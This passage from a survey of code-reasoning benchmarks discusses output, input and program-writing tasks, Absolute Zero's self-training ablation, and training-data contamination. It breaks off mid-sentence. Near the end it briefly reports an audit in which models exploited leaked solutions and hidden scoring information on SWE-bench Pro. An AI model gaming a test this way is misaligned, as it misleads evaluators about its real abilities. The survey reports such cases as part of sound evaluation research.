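- It can submit a program, at most twice. Testing software looks for an input on which the program and the hidden function differ. If it finds one, the model receives it as a counterexample, along with both outputs.

The model succeeds if the software finds no difference for its final program. Wei and colleagues ran 18 models on two versions of the benchmark. One shows the function's real name, such as `is_palindrome`, and the other calls every function `solution`. The table gives success rates in percent for some of the models, all of them long since replaced by stronger ones:

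| Model | Name hidden | Name shown | Pairs seen, name hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 52.7 | 59.5 | 16.0 |
| o1-mini | 47.7 | 53.2 | 21.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.3 | 49.8 | 20.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.8 | 39.0 | 24.6 |
| GPT-4o | 28.7 | 37.8 | 25.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.7 | 19.3 | 28.6 |

Showing the function's name as a hint raises o3-mini's score by about seven points and GPT-4o's by about nine. When Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on worked solutions, its score rose by 6.0 points with the names shown but only 1.3 with them hidden, so most of the gain seems to have come from learning to use the names.

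To find out whether ten pairs are enough, Wei and colleagues looked at the first program that o3-mini wrote for each problem, across both versions:

| First program | Share of problems |
|---|---|
| Fits the ten pairs and passes the oracle | 38.9% |
| Fits the ten pairs but fails the oracle | 28.7% |
| Doesn't fit the ten pairs | 32.4% |

The "oracle" is the testing software. More than two in five of the programs that fitted all ten pairs were wrong. Wei and colleagues take this as evidence that the pairs underspecify the function. Any finite set of pairs does, however, and the figures don't show whether a better reasoner would have chosen the right program from the same ten. The programs in the last row failed in a different way, by contradicting examples the model had been given. The model couldn't run its program before submitting it, so the gap between proposing a rule and applying it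 may be partly responsible.

Extra questions helped o3-mini only modestly. It solved 51.3% of the problems across both versions when it could see only the original ten pairs, and 56.1% when it could see 30. Only 38.9% of its first programs passed, so the chance to revise after a counterexample probably mattered more than the questions did. A counterexample always exposes a mistake, while a question the model thinks up may not.

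### Why no checker is perfect

CodeARC's testing software can miss a difference between two programs. Better software would miss fewer, but no checker can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they agree on every input. To see why, take any program q and consider these two functions, where `finishes_within(q, n)` runs q for n steps and reports whether it has finished:

```python
def a(n):
    return finishes_within(q, n)

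def b(n):
    return False
```

Both functions always return an answer. If q never finishes, a returns `False` for every n, so the two functions agree everywhere. If q finishes, they disagree for every large enough n. A perfect checker could therefore determine, for any program q, whether it finishes by comparing a with b. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs, so a perfect checker can't exist. Chan and Cotterell cite a more general theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953.

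The proof rules out a method that always works, but people can still settle particular cases, such as f and `s.rstrip("e")`. One input on which the programs differ proves that they are not equivalent, while a pass means only that the software hasn't found such an input yet.

It can be debatable whether a program that differs from the hidden function is wrong. In one CodeARC problem, the hidden function checks whether the items in a collection are all different. The model wrote a program that compares every pair of items, and it fitted the examples. The oracle rejected it after testing an input with items that Python can't put in a set. The hidden function uses a set, so it stops with an error on that input, while the model's program returns an answer. The model then switched to a set and passed. A user who wanted to check for duplicates might well have preferred the first program, since it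 works on more inputs.

Such decisions greatly affect the score. *Codoku* reports a September 2026 rerun of CodeARC that used a single model and agent (apparently GLM 5.2 with the coding tool OpenCode) and a limit of five minutes per task. The success rate ranged from 57.4% to 72.6%, depending only on how strict the checker was. This 15-point difference is larger than the one between o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 in the original study. The lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate, because a strict checker may reject programs that differ from the hidden function only in unimportant ways, while a lenient one may accept wrong programs. Nor does 57.4% show a small advance on o3-mini's 52.7%, since the agent, the time limit and probably the checker were all different.

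### Choosing the next question

In CodeARC, the model chooses its own questions. Chan and Cotterell instead calculate which question to ask. Suppose the four programs in the first table are equally likely. An answer about "beea" identifies one of the four, which gives two bits of information. An answer about "tea" gives at least one bit, because even in the worst case it rules out half of the programs. An answer about "see" gives no information. In general, an answer gives at least −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability of the most likely answer.

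Their algorithm works like this:

1. A language model writes a batch of candidate programs from the starting pairs.
2. The algorithm runs them all on a fixed random set of inputs and groups together those that agree on every one.
3. It picks the input whose answer should tell it most about which group is right, and asks the hidden function for the output.
4. It discards every program that got that output wrong, and has the model write a new batch if too few remain.
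5. It stops when one group holds more than half of the total probability, and returns a program from that group.

Grouping the programs avoids the equivalence problem by settling for less, namely agreement on the random set. Chan and Cotterell also prove a limit on the number of questions. If the right group starts with probability p, no more than one half, and every answer is worth at least γ bits, the algorithm stops after at most

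⌊(1/γ) · log₂(1/(2p))⌋ + 1

questions, where the brackets mean rounding down. For a group with a starting probability of 1/64 and answers worth at least one bit, that is six. By contrast, someone testing a program on random inputs needs more and more of them as the acceptable error rate gets smaller.

They tested the algorithm on CodeARC in November 2026 with six small models. The table gives accuracy in percent when the models started with ten pairs:

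| Model | Model chooses its questions | Algorithm chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 11.3 | 33.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.6 | 32.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.2 | 27.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 29.9 | 41.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.5 | 17.6 |
| Ministral 8B | 26.4 | 22.6 |

Five of the six models improved with the algorithm, even though models that chose their own questions could also test two programs against the oracle and the algorithm got no counterexamples. But the choice of question doesn't seem to explain the higher accuracy. Other ways of choosing, including picking inputs at random, reached about the same accuracy within the algorithm but took more questions. Much of the benefit probably came from keeping many candidate programs and discarding those that failed.

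The algorithm's main weakness is the language model's overconfidence. The group to which a model gave the highest probability was right far less often than that probability implied. If a model gave `s.rstrip("e")` a probability of 60% after seeing "xxxxaaee" and "bee", the algorithm would stop and return the wrong program without asking anything. The proof guarantees the right answer only when no wrong group starts out more probable than the right one.

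### PBEBench and long chains of rules

CodeARC's functions vary in many ways at once, which makes it hard to tell why a model fails. *PBEBench* (Naik, Prakam and colleagues, 2025) mainly varies the number of steps in the hidden program. Each step replaces every occurrence of one short string with another. The idea comes from historical linguistics, where researchers try to work out which sound changes, in which order, turned the words of an ancestral language into those of a later one.

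The example in their prompt has three pairs:

- "abc" becomes "edc"
- "ebc" becomes "edc"
- "aba" stays the same

One solution is to replace "bc" with "dc" and then "ad" with "ed", which turns "abc" into "adc" and then "edc". In the opposite order, the result would be "adc", because "abc" contains no "ad" to replace. Linguists say that the "bc" rule "feeds" the "ad" rule. A rule can also "bleed" a later one by removing the text that the later rule would have replaced.

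The small language doesn't remove the ambiguity. Replacing "abc" with "edc" and "ebc" with "edc" also fits all three pairs, but it amounts to a lookup table. Naik and colleagues accept any chain of rules that produces the required outputs, and they don't use held-out inputs. Their test therefore checks that a program fits the examples but not that it generalises, which programming by example also requires. In the main version, memorising is at least impractical, because a chain of at most 20 rules has to fit 50 pairs, and each rule can replace no more than three letters.

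The easier version, PBEBench-Lite, has five pairs per problem and hidden chains of two to five rules. GPT-5 solved 72.4% of these problems, and OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b solved 62.5%. Reasoning made an enormous difference: Qwen3-32B solved 41.9% with a chain of thought and 1.8% without one. On the main version and an extension with still longer chains, success fell steeply. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in at least one of several attempts:

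| Rules in the hidden chain | gpt-oss-120b, 32 attempts | GPT-5, 4 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | – |
| 10 | 84 | – |
| 15 | 50 | – |
| 20 | 5 | 34 |
| 25 | – | 14 |
| 30 | – | 5 |

Allowing several attempts is fair here, because a solver could check each chain against the given pairs and submit one that fits. With a single attempt, GPT-5 solved 15% of the 20-rule problems and 1% of the 30-rule problems. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and newer models can probably handle longer chains.

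Naik and colleagues point out that the number of possible chains grows exponentially with their length. With 52 upper- and lower-case letters and up to three letters on each side of a rule, there are about 20 billion possible rules, and so roughly 10²⁰⁶ chains of 20 rules. This count overstates the difficulty for a sensible solver, which can ignore any rule whose text never appears in the strings. The task is still hard because the solver is given only the strings at the start and end of the chain, and a later rule may have removed the evidence of an earlier one.

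The PBEBench paper concludes that the difficulty comes from the way the rules interact, but one of its experiments suggests otherwise for short chains. Models were given the correct rules in the wrong order and asked for the right order. GPT-5 succeeded 99.7% of the time, so its trouble on PBEBench-Lite must have been mostly in finding the rules. But a chain of five rules has only 120 possible orders, few enough to try them all, so the result may not carry over to chains of 20.

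Some failures occur because the model runs out of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), not because it is poor at induction. On chains of ten rules, GPT-5 solved 61% of the problems at low reasoning effort with a limit of 8,192 tokens. At medium effort and the same limit, it solved only 39%, because in 61% of cases it was still reasoning when the tokens ran out. A higher limit raised its score to 94%. *FindStatBench* reports the same problem with other reasoning models, which sometimes reached their limit before writing any code. A low score on a long induction problem is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the token limit.

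More examples didn't help either. When Naik and colleagues raised the number of pairs from five to 50 while keeping the chains short, gpt-oss-120b's score fell from 62.5% to 55.4%. The model only has to fit the pairs, not identify the right rule, so each additional pair is another that its program can get wrong. In ordinary induction, more evidence should make the right rule easier to identify.

The team also tested models on 21 sound-change problems from real languages, with 50 word pairs each. The best open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, solved a third of them in 32 attempts. Models' scores on these problems had a rank correlation of 0.83 with their scores on PBEBench-Lite, and 0.81 with their scores on SLR-Bench, a test of logical rule-finding unrelated to linguistics. There were too few models and problems to distinguish these correlations, so the one with PBEBench-Lite may reflect general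 reasoning ability as much as any skill at finding chains of rules.

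## Whether the three families measure three different abilities

A benchmark can have three parts without measuring three abilities, because a strong model may do well on all of them for the same reason. To show that output prediction, input prediction and programming by example measure different abilities, researchers would have to establish three things:

- Each task requires the form of inference whose name it bears.
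- Models' scores on the tasks come apart.
- The form of inference causes the difference, and not the scoring, the difficulty of the programs or something else that varies between the tests.

The evidence on the first two is mixed, and the experiments so far are too uneven to settle the third.

### Disagreement over the names

The main dispute is about whether writing a rule from examples is induction, as in the program tests, or abduction, as in *An Incomplete Loop* (Liu, Neubig and Andreas, 2024). The paper compares three ways of getting a language model to do a new task. In deduction, the model receives a rule, such as y = 5x + 3, and applies it to an input, such as −3. In induction, the model receives only examples, such as 5 becoming 28, and predicts the next output without stating a rule. In abduction, the model writes down a rule that would explain the examples, often choosing the best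 of several, and then applies that rule.

In a footnote, they acknowledge that several recent papers call similar methods inductive. They argue that "abductive" fits better whenever a method evaluates hypotheses and selects one, which is close to Harman's sense of the word. They therefore class Qiu and colleagues' work as abductive, although Qiu and colleagues describe it as a test of induction.

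A few months later, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Inductive or Deductive?*, used a similar method and called it induction. Their model writes a Python function from examples, and an interpreter applies the function to new inputs. They don't regard predicting an output directly from examples as a pure test of induction, because the model has to both infer a rule and apply it, so a wrong answer could come from either step.

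| Task | Program tests | Liu, Neubig and Andreas | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply a known rule to an input | Deduction | Deduction | Deduction |
| Predict an output directly from examples | Not included | Induction | Induction mixed with deduction |
| Write a rule that fits the examples | Induction | Abduction | Induction |
| Find an input that gives a known output | Abduction | Not included | Not included |

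Papers also classify individual datasets differently. Zhao and colleagues use MiniARC, a set of small coloured grids, to test induction, but *Wiring the 'Why'*, a survey by Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), lists it under abduction. The survey defines abduction as generating hypotheses, selecting among them, or both, which is broad enough to include most programming by example. The technical report for Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model that Alibaba released in 2024, even swaps the descriptions of CRUXEval's two tasks, describing the input test as asking for outputs and the output test as asking for inputs.

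Only "deduction" means the same thing in all the papers. Peirce's bean scheme supports the program tests' use of "induction", and Harman's account supports using "abduction" when a model compares several rules, so both usages have some basis. But a finding about abduction in one paper may concern what another calls induction. The label "abduction" is also doubtful for input prediction, which a model can often do by solving constraints backwards. It is therefore safer to compare results by task than by the name of the reasoning type.

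### Input and output scores rise together

The best evidence that two of the families overlap comes from *CRUXEval*, whose authors tested 20 models on the same 800 functions in both directions. These are some of the pass@1 scores, without a chain of thought:

| Model | Input prediction | Output prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-1 | 13.9 | 23.3 |
| StarCoder 15.5B | 31.6 | 33.3 |
| Code Llama 13B | 39.0 | 38.4 |
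| WizardCoder 34B | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| Code Llama 34B | 46.5 | 41.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.2 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4 | 67.1 | 63.4 |

Across all 20 models, the two sets of scores correlate at about 0.94. A few extreme models account for part of this, but the correlation is still about 0.83 without GPT-4 and the two very small Phi models. The team had considered the tasks quite different, and suggested that the ability to reason about code may carry over from one task to another.

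A correlation like this could arise because larger models with more training are better at both tasks, even if the tasks have little in common. Similarly, children with bigger feet tend to read better because both foot size and reading ability depend on age.

WizardCoder is some evidence that getting better at one programming task doesn't automatically improve the others. It is Code Llama 34B trained further on material from OpenAI's models. That training raised its score on HumanEval, which tests writing functions from descriptions, from 53.7% to 73.2%. On CRUXEval, its score for predicting outputs hardly changed and its score for predicting inputs fell by almost four points, though the two scores remained close together.

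The results look different for individual functions. When the team compared how hard each function was in the two directions, they found "little to no correlation". Two of GPT-4's mistakes show how this can happen, both made with a chain of thought:

- GPT-4 kept getting the output of the "Half Life" function wrong. Going backwards is easier, because any number from 1,000 upwards gives the expected output, "Not found".
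- Another function writes each letter of a string followed by its lower-case form, so "lalak" becomes "llaallaakk". This is easy to follow forwards. Asked for an input that gives "llaallaakk", GPT-4 answered "LAK", which actually gives "LlAaKk".

However, some functions were hard for both input and output prediction. With a chain of thought, GPT-4 failed all ten attempts to predict an input for 65 functions, and it never predicted the correct output for 54. The two groups had 22 functions in common. If the two kinds of failure were unrelated, only about four functions would be in both.

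Asking for a chain of thought also raised GPT-3.5's output score by 13.3 points but left its input score almost unchanged. Together, these results suggest that the two tasks draw on many of the same abilities, though each has some difficulties of its own. CRUXEval is no longer much use for studying this in the best models, because their output scores are close to 100%.

### A gap inside induction

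Liu, Neubig and Andreas found a clearer separation, but it is within what the program tests treat as induction. In one experiment, models had to work out linear functions, y = ax + b, where a and b were whole numbers between −20 and 20. Each of the 200 questions came with five examples. GPT-4 Turbo answered 30% correctly from the examples alone and 96% when it was given the true function.

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, stating the right rule had almost no correlation (0.0013) with predicting the right output directly from the examples. The correlation couldn't be calculated for GPT-4 Turbo because it nearly always chose the right rule.

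Another experiment used an invented language in which, for example, "lug" means blue. GPT-4 Turbo and the smallest Llama 2 model translated it better with rules they had written themselves than with the correct grammar, even though some of their own rules were wrong. The third experiment used Kalamang, a real language with fewer than 200 speakers. The GPT models translated it slightly better when they had inferred the right meanings of words.

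These models are old, and the link between stating a rule and using it may be stronger in newer ones. Still, if two ways of generalising from the same examples can be this weakly related, even a single score for induction may combine more than one ability.

### Which form looks hardest depends on the test

Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o was usually better at deduction than at abduction on CRUXEval. Salimi and colleagues found a much larger gap when they pooled results from three recent studies, most of them not about code. Median accuracy was 79.96% for deduction, 42.50% for abduction and 28.8% for induction. When they paired deduction and abduction results from the same model and method, most pairs had high deductive accuracy but abductive accuracy below 50%, so doing well at deduction did not guarantee doing well at abduction. The pairs of abduction and induction results were fewer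 and showed no clear pattern.

The survey warns that there are few controlled comparisons. The pooled figures combine different datasets, prompts and fine-tuned models, so the deductive tests may have been easier. In the survey's own experiments, scores varied widely between tests even within abduction. The strongest models were nearly perfect on AbductionRules, which has short, tightly constrained answers. On ProofWriter, where the model also has to supply something missing from a set of facts and rules, the best score was 21.5%. That gap is much larger than the one between the medians for deduction and abduction. ProofWriter's scoring may be partly responsible, because several missing facts can be plausible and exact matching accepts only the expected one.

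The survey also compared two versions of a medical test, both of which it classes as abduction. When models ranked a given list of diseases, the strongest put the correct one in its top three 98.7% of the time. When they had to propose the diseases themselves, the best figure was 63.0%.

Cheng and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about induction, that it is easier for language models than deduction. To their credit, they tested both with the same underlying rules. In one task, models added two-digit numbers in an unusual base, such as base 8, which uses only the digits 0 to 7. In the deductive version, the model was told the base and had to do the sum. In the inductive version, it was given eight worked sums and had to write a program for adding in the same base, which Python then ran. GPT-4's programs were right every time, both in this task and in others on word order, compass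 directions and ciphers. GPT-4 rarely got a perfect score on the deductive versions.

But the inductive version was easier. One of the example sums is 76 + 76 = 174. Six plus six is twelve, and the answer ends in 4, so the carried 1 must stand for eight, which means the base is 8. Python then does the arithmetic. In the deductive version, the model had to do unfamiliar arithmetic itself, and the comparison didn't include chain-of-thought prompting. Cheng and colleagues deliberately chose tasks in which only one rule would fit, and they acknowledge that finding the rule could become overwhelmingly hard with a wider range of possible rules.

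So deduction is the easiest in one comparison and harder than induction in another. The tests differ in so many ways that neither ranking is strong evidence about the forms of inference themselves.

### How Absolute Zero trains on all three

Training experiments can get closer to the cause. If two tasks depend on separate abilities, practice at one should do little for the other.

*CRUXEval* tried a simple version of this by training Code Llama 34B on examples from nearly 139,000 functions, written either as `f(input) == output` or as `output == f(input)`. Because a language model writes from left to right, the first format trains it to predict outputs and the second to predict inputs. Training on the format for the other task still improved accuracy over the original model, but for input prediction, accuracy was almost ten points lower than after training on the matching format. Some of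 the ability therefore seems to transfer. The remaining gap may be due to the change of format, because the model didn't seem to have fully learned that the two ways of writing the equation are equivalent.

*Absolute Zero* (2025) is a larger experiment, in which one model both sets and solves the problems. It begins with a single trivial program that returns its input unchanged, and training then repeats these steps:

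1. For output and input questions, the model looks at some earlier problems and writes a new program with an input. Python runs the program to find the output.
2. For program questions, the model takes an existing program, writes new inputs for it and adds a verbal hint. Python again supplies the outputs.
3. The software rejects programs that fail, return nothing or use certain unsafe packages. It also runs each output or input problem's program twice and rejects it if the results differ.
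4. The model tries to solve the accepted problems, and Python checks its answers.
5. The training method adjusts the model according to the rewards for setting and solving problems.

A correct solution earns a reward of 1. The reward for setting a problem depends on r, the share of attempts that solve it:

reward = 1 − r if r is between 0 and 1, and 0 if r is exactly 0 or 1

A problem the model solves in one attempt out of eight therefore scores 0.875, and one it solves in four out of eight scores 0.5. The formula gives the highest score to the hardest problems that the model solves at least once, although the paper says it favours problems of moderate difficulty.

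The method compares each reward with the average for the same task and role. It compares a correct answer to a hard input question only with other answers to input questions, so a family doesn't lose influence just because it is harder.

### What the ablation left out

An ablation is an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what they contribute. The team trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B with fewer tasks and tested them on code writing and mathematics, with these average scores:

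| Training | Code | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Deduction only | 54.6 | 32.0 | 43.3 |
| Deduction and abduction | 54.2 | 33.3 | 43.8 |
| All three | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |

The team concluded that each task contributes "in a distinct and essential way". The table doesn't support this for abduction, which added only half a point overall and came with a slightly lower code score. Half a point is very little here, because two more correct answers across the 2024 and 2025 AIME competition papers, which are two of the six mathematics tests and have 30 questions each, would raise the overall score by slightly more than that.

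Induction looks more useful, since adding it raised the score by three points, nearly all from mathematics. But the team tried only three of the seven possible combinations of tasks, leaving out induction alone, abduction alone, and induction with just one of the others. Deduction and induction might have reached 46.8 without abduction, and induction might have reached it alone. The greater variety of problems in the full version may also have helped.

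The ablation measured code writing and mathematics, so it also can't show whether practice at predicting inputs helps a model predict outputs. Testing that would give much more direct evidence on whether the abilities are separate.

The model's answers grew longer during training, most of all on input questions. For one of its own problems, it had to find a list of numbers and a target that make a program return 1. The model tried [1, 2] with a target of 1, traced the program and found that this input didn't work. After three more failures it tried [2, −1, 1], and the trace ended in 1.

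Each of those guesses required the model to predict an output. The trained models also had to predict outputs when they checked the programs they wrote against each example. A model that is bad at following code will therefore struggle in all three families. This may explain much of the correlation in *CRUXEval*. Longer answers to input questions may also just contain more traces, rather than reflect a separate ability.

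### Later work on self-training

To test whether Absolute Zero gives models new abilities, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) compared models before and after training in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, allowing different numbers of attempts per problem. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the original models caught up or did slightly better with many. This suggests that training mostly made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already find occasionally. If so, the ablation is better evidence of which kinds of practice make a model more reliable than of which abilities it has.

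They also replaced the reward for setting problems with one that was highest when the model solved a problem in half of its attempts. Accuracy fell by 2%, so the method doesn't seem to depend on problems of truly moderate difficulty.

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, used the same three tasks to estimate how much a model can learn from each kind of problem. They trained models on the problems and added up how much better each token became to predict:

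learnable information ≈ sum over tokens of [log(1/p before learning it) − log(1/p after training)]

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. With logarithms to base 2, a token whose probability rises from 1/8 to 1/2 contributes 3 − 1 = 2 bits. Induction problems contained substantially more learnable information than the other two kinds, which agrees with the ablation. But the measure adds up the contributions of all tokens, and the answer to an induction problem is a whole program, so longer answers may explain some of the difference. The team also points out that what a model learns from the data may not help it solve the task. During repeated rounds of self-training, the amount of learnable information fluctuated sharply instead of growing steadily.

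*More*, from October 2026, still has the model set its own problems, and teaches it to choose between answering directly, writing a short or long chain of thought, and writing code. Its 7B model averaged 42.3 in mathematics, compared with 38.4 for Absolute Zero. The improvement comes from changing how the model reasons about each problem, and *More* also begins with training on existing questions, so the result does little to separate the three tasks.

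The contrast was sharper in Meta's experiment with a smaller Code World Model, where training on records of running programs greatly improved output prediction but not bug fixing in real software. However, bug fixing is not one of the three families, and it also involves searching through a project and writing new code.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would start with the same programs in all three families. Zhao and colleagues used the same programs for output and input prediction but different ones for induction. Including induction would not be hard, since Absolute Zero already takes the programs for its induction problems from its other two tasks. A tester could do the same with a fixed set of functions.

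Matching the difficulty is harder because the three tasks have no common unit for it. In the running example f, predicting an output takes two operations. Finding an input requires noticing that at least one e must have come after the final a's, and writing the program requires examples that rule out simpler programs. Functions that are easy to run forwards may be hard to run backwards, so choosing them wouldn't help.

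Reversals between models could help distinguish a difference in ability from a difference in difficulty. If two tests measured the same ability and one was just harder, the better model should do better on both, apart from chance. If one model beat another at predicting inputs but lost at predicting outputs, that would be evidence that the two tasks measure different abilities. *CRUXEval* reports a possible case. Phind v2 beat the smaller DeepSeek Coder Instruct by 47.9% to 36.6% on inputs but lost by 38.3% to 41.0% on outputs. However, the margin on outputs is small, and the team had to use a different prompt for Phind's outputs. A convincing reversal would be larger and would appear on several sets of functions with the same prompts.

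The three families would have to match in test conditions too, with the same number of attempts, the same amount of reasoning allowed and the same credit for a correct answer. Testers would also need to estimate how often a guess succeeds, particularly when the task is to find an input.

Testers could separate proposing an answer from checking it by running the input and program questions twice, once with the model alone and once with an interpreter that checks its guesses. If the interpreter almost eliminated the gap in scores between these questions and output prediction, that would suggest the model mainly had trouble following the code. A large remaining gap would suggest that it had trouble finding good candidates.

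Finally, an experiment could train a model on each of the seven combinations of the three families, with the same total number of problems each time, and then test each trained model on unseen functions in all three. If the abilities are separate, training on input prediction should mainly improve input prediction, even when the problem format changes, and the same should hold for output prediction. If training on output prediction alone improved all three families about equally, that would suggest they rely on a single ability to follow code.

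## Contamination: when the answers were in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It can make even a carefully matched experiment hard to interpret. It is hard to avoid in programming tests because testers usually publish their questions and answers online, where AI companies collect training data, and many of the programs were public before anyone used them in a test.

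### What can leak, and which questions it answers

Suppose a model's training data contained the code of f, followed by the line `assert f("xxxxaaee") == "xxxxaa"`. The model could then predict the output by reproducing that line, without working through either `rstrip` call. It could predict an input the same way. If a programming-by-example task used the same input-output pair, the model could reproduce f from memory.

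Sometimes the training data contains a benchmark program but not its test inputs and outputs. This helps a model little with output or input prediction, because the prompt already includes the code. In programming by example, however, the program is the answer. Testing on held-out inputs doesn't prevent contamination from raising the score, because a correctly recalled program also gives the right outputs for those inputs.

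A near copy can be almost as useful. The following function has a different name and layout, but it does exactly what f does:

```python
def clean_word(word):
    word = word.rstrip("a")
    return word.rstrip("e")
```

A model that has memorized `clean_word` has a complete answer to the programming-by-example task. The memorized code helps much less with output prediction, unless it appeared in the training data with the same input.

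*Codoku* warns that an agent with web access can also find an answer during the test. This isn't strictly contamination, because the answer didn't come from the training data, but it can inflate scores in all three families. The answer may even be in the test environment. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro, which tests models on changing real software. Models had exploited leaked solutions and hidden information about the scoring, and they did "substantially worse" once the auditors removed these.

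Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, tested which parts of a test item must appear in the training data before scores rise. They trained small models from scratch on data that included the questions alone, the answers alone, both in separate places, or each question paired with its answer. They couldn't retrain the larger LLaMA and StarCoder, so they took test items from those models' published training data and compared them with altered versions that the models hadn't seen.

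Only leaked pairs made a significant difference, raising LLaMA's and StarCoder's scores for writing code by 5.6% to 21.8%. On this evidence, a leaked function might help little in programming by example unless its examples leaked too. But these models are old, and the scores measured how closely the code resembled a reference solution, not whether it worked. Altering the questions may also have made the questions themselves harder.

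### Practising on new questions

A model can train on the same kind of question as a test without seeing any of the test's items. *CODEI/O* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trained models this way on a large scale. It used DeepSeek-V2.5 to turn public and in-house code into about 450,000 executable functions, each with an input generator. Running the functions produced 3.5 million questions, about half asking for an output and half for an input. DeepSeek-V2.5 also wrote a chain of thought for each question.

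Four smaller models trained on these questions before their general training in following instructions. All of them then did better on CRUXEval than the same models without the practice:

| Model | Inputs, without practice | Inputs, with practice | Outputs, without practice | Outputs, with practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 61.3 | 63.6 | 60.0 | 64.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.5 | 50.1 | 46.9 | 53.3 |
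| DeepSeek Coder v2 Lite | 53.0 | 58.4 | 54.9 | 62.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 62.5 | 65.0 | 66.9 | 70.3 |

Li and colleagues checked whether leaked questions could explain the gains. They flagged any test question that shared a run of 13 words or symbols with the training data, ignoring punctuation and numbers. The check flagged 0.1% of CRUXEval, but 21.5% of a test based on problems from the competition site LeetCode. Most of those matches came from related problems with shared wording, such as "Two Sum I" and "Two Sum II". The gains were almost the same on the unflagged questions, so leaked text probably wasn't responsible.

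After practice of this kind, a score is still a valid measure of how well the model predicts outputs, but it is a poor basis for comparing the general reasoning of two models if only one of them has practised. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt make this argument about language models in general in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024). They argue that such training can make one family of models seem better than another, though they don't consider it malpractice. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, newer models seemed to make better use of computing power than older ones, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for training on the task.

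In *CodeReasoner* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict the inputs and outputs of code did better than GPT-4o at predicting inputs. This result doesn't show that the small model was better at abduction in general.

Still, the practice seems to teach more than the question format. Qwen's score on DROP, a reading test with no code, rose from 70.7 to 76.4 after the CODEI/O training. In *ExecVerify* (2026), training on a related set of tasks raised a 7B model's accuracy from 56.0% to 64.7% on functions that use outside libraries.

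Li and colleagues also trained Qwen on each half of their questions separately. Training only on input prediction raised its score on output prediction by 4.5 points, nearly as much as training on output prediction itself (5.6 points). Training only on output prediction did not improve input prediction. One would expect this if finding an input involves guessing one and then tracing the program forwards, though the differences are small and come from a single model.

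Shao, Li and colleagues, in *Case2Code*, produced similar large-scale training data for programming by example.

### Searching the training data

The most direct way to find contamination is to search the training data for the test items. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched two public collections, the Pile and the Stack, for the reference solutions to HumanEval and to MBPP, another set of short Python problems.

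They first slid a window along the files and measured how many characters would have to change to turn each passage into the solution. They then ran the 500 closest passages through a plagiarism detector that ignores variable names and spacing. They gave each passage the higher of its two scores, and a score of 100 meant that the solution was in the data.

Both steps were necessary. One MBPP solution checks whether all the items in a collection are different, and the Stack had nearly the same code under the name `is_simple`, for checking graphs. The plagiarism detector caught this despite the different names. But it missed a commented-out solution, which the character count found easily.

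| Test | Solutions found in the Pile | Solutions found in the Stack |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 12.2% | 18.9% |
| MBPP | 3.6% | 20.8% |

The makers of the Stack had already tried to remove both tests from it by matching text.

StarCoderBase, which was trained on the Stack, solved 72% of the tenth of MBPP problems with the closest matches in that dataset and only 22% of the tenth with the most distant ones. This gap alone doesn't prove that the model was recalling solutions, since common problems may be both easier and more often copied. As a control, Riddell and colleagues used models trained on the Pile. StarCoderBase did better on the MBPP problems whose solutions were in the Stack than on the rest, while the Pile models generally did worse on them, so those problems weren't simply easier.

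The search would still have missed solutions written differently. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for such matches in the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish everything it trains on. They converted each text into a list of numbers representing its content, selected the texts closest to each test item, and had a language model judge whether they posed or solved the same task.

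Researchers searched 1% of the data from the first stage of training and found at least one near copy of every MBPP problem and of 76% of problems from the competition site CodeForces. The full data probably contains near copies of more CodeForces problems. The researchers then ran filters that AI companies use to remove test items. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the near copies, and all the filters together removed 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

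The figure for MBPP is less alarming than it seems. One MBPP problem is to flatten a nested list, which programmers do often, and a person who has done it before isn't cheating. The important question is whether training on near copies improves a model's programming or only its MBPP score.

Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on copies of half of the MBPP problems. Exact copies raised accuracy on that half by 17 points, and reworded copies raised it by 9. On the other half, which the model had not been given, exact copies raised accuracy by only 2 points, but reworded copies raised it by 7. Scores on related tests generally didn't improve. So the model had learned something that carried over to unseen MBPP problems but not much further. Removing every leaked problem from a test after training wouldn't correct for this, because scores on the remaining problems would also be too high.

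All these searches require access to the training data. Companies rarely publish it for their leading models, which makes a direct comparison "practically impossible", according to *Keep Evaluation Fair* (2026).

### Asking a model to complete a test item

A tester who doesn't have the training data can check for contamination by giving the model part of an item and seeing whether it produces the rest. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an automated version. For each task in SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 had 15 turns to get three other models to produce details of the task or its solution. Another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't included too much of this information in its prompts.

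All three models reproduced parts of some tasks:

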